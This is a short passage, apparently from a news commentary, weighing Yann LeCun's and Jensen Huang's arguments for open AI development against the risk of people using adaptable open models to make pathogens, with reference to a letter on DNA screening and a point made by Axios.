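LeCun's argument does not cover people who use AI to make a pathogen. Neither he nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia is listed among the letter's signatories, but that shows little about their views on DNA screening, since the organisers may never have asked them to sign.

Huang, who agreed with President Trump in September that there was too much alarm about AI, has argued that developing AI in the open makes it safer because more people can examine it. Openness has often worked well for ordinary software, where outsiders find flaws and the makers fix them, but the argument is harder to make for pathogens. Axios notes that anyone can adapt an open model in private, beyond regulators' reach, and that the developer cannot take back the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.
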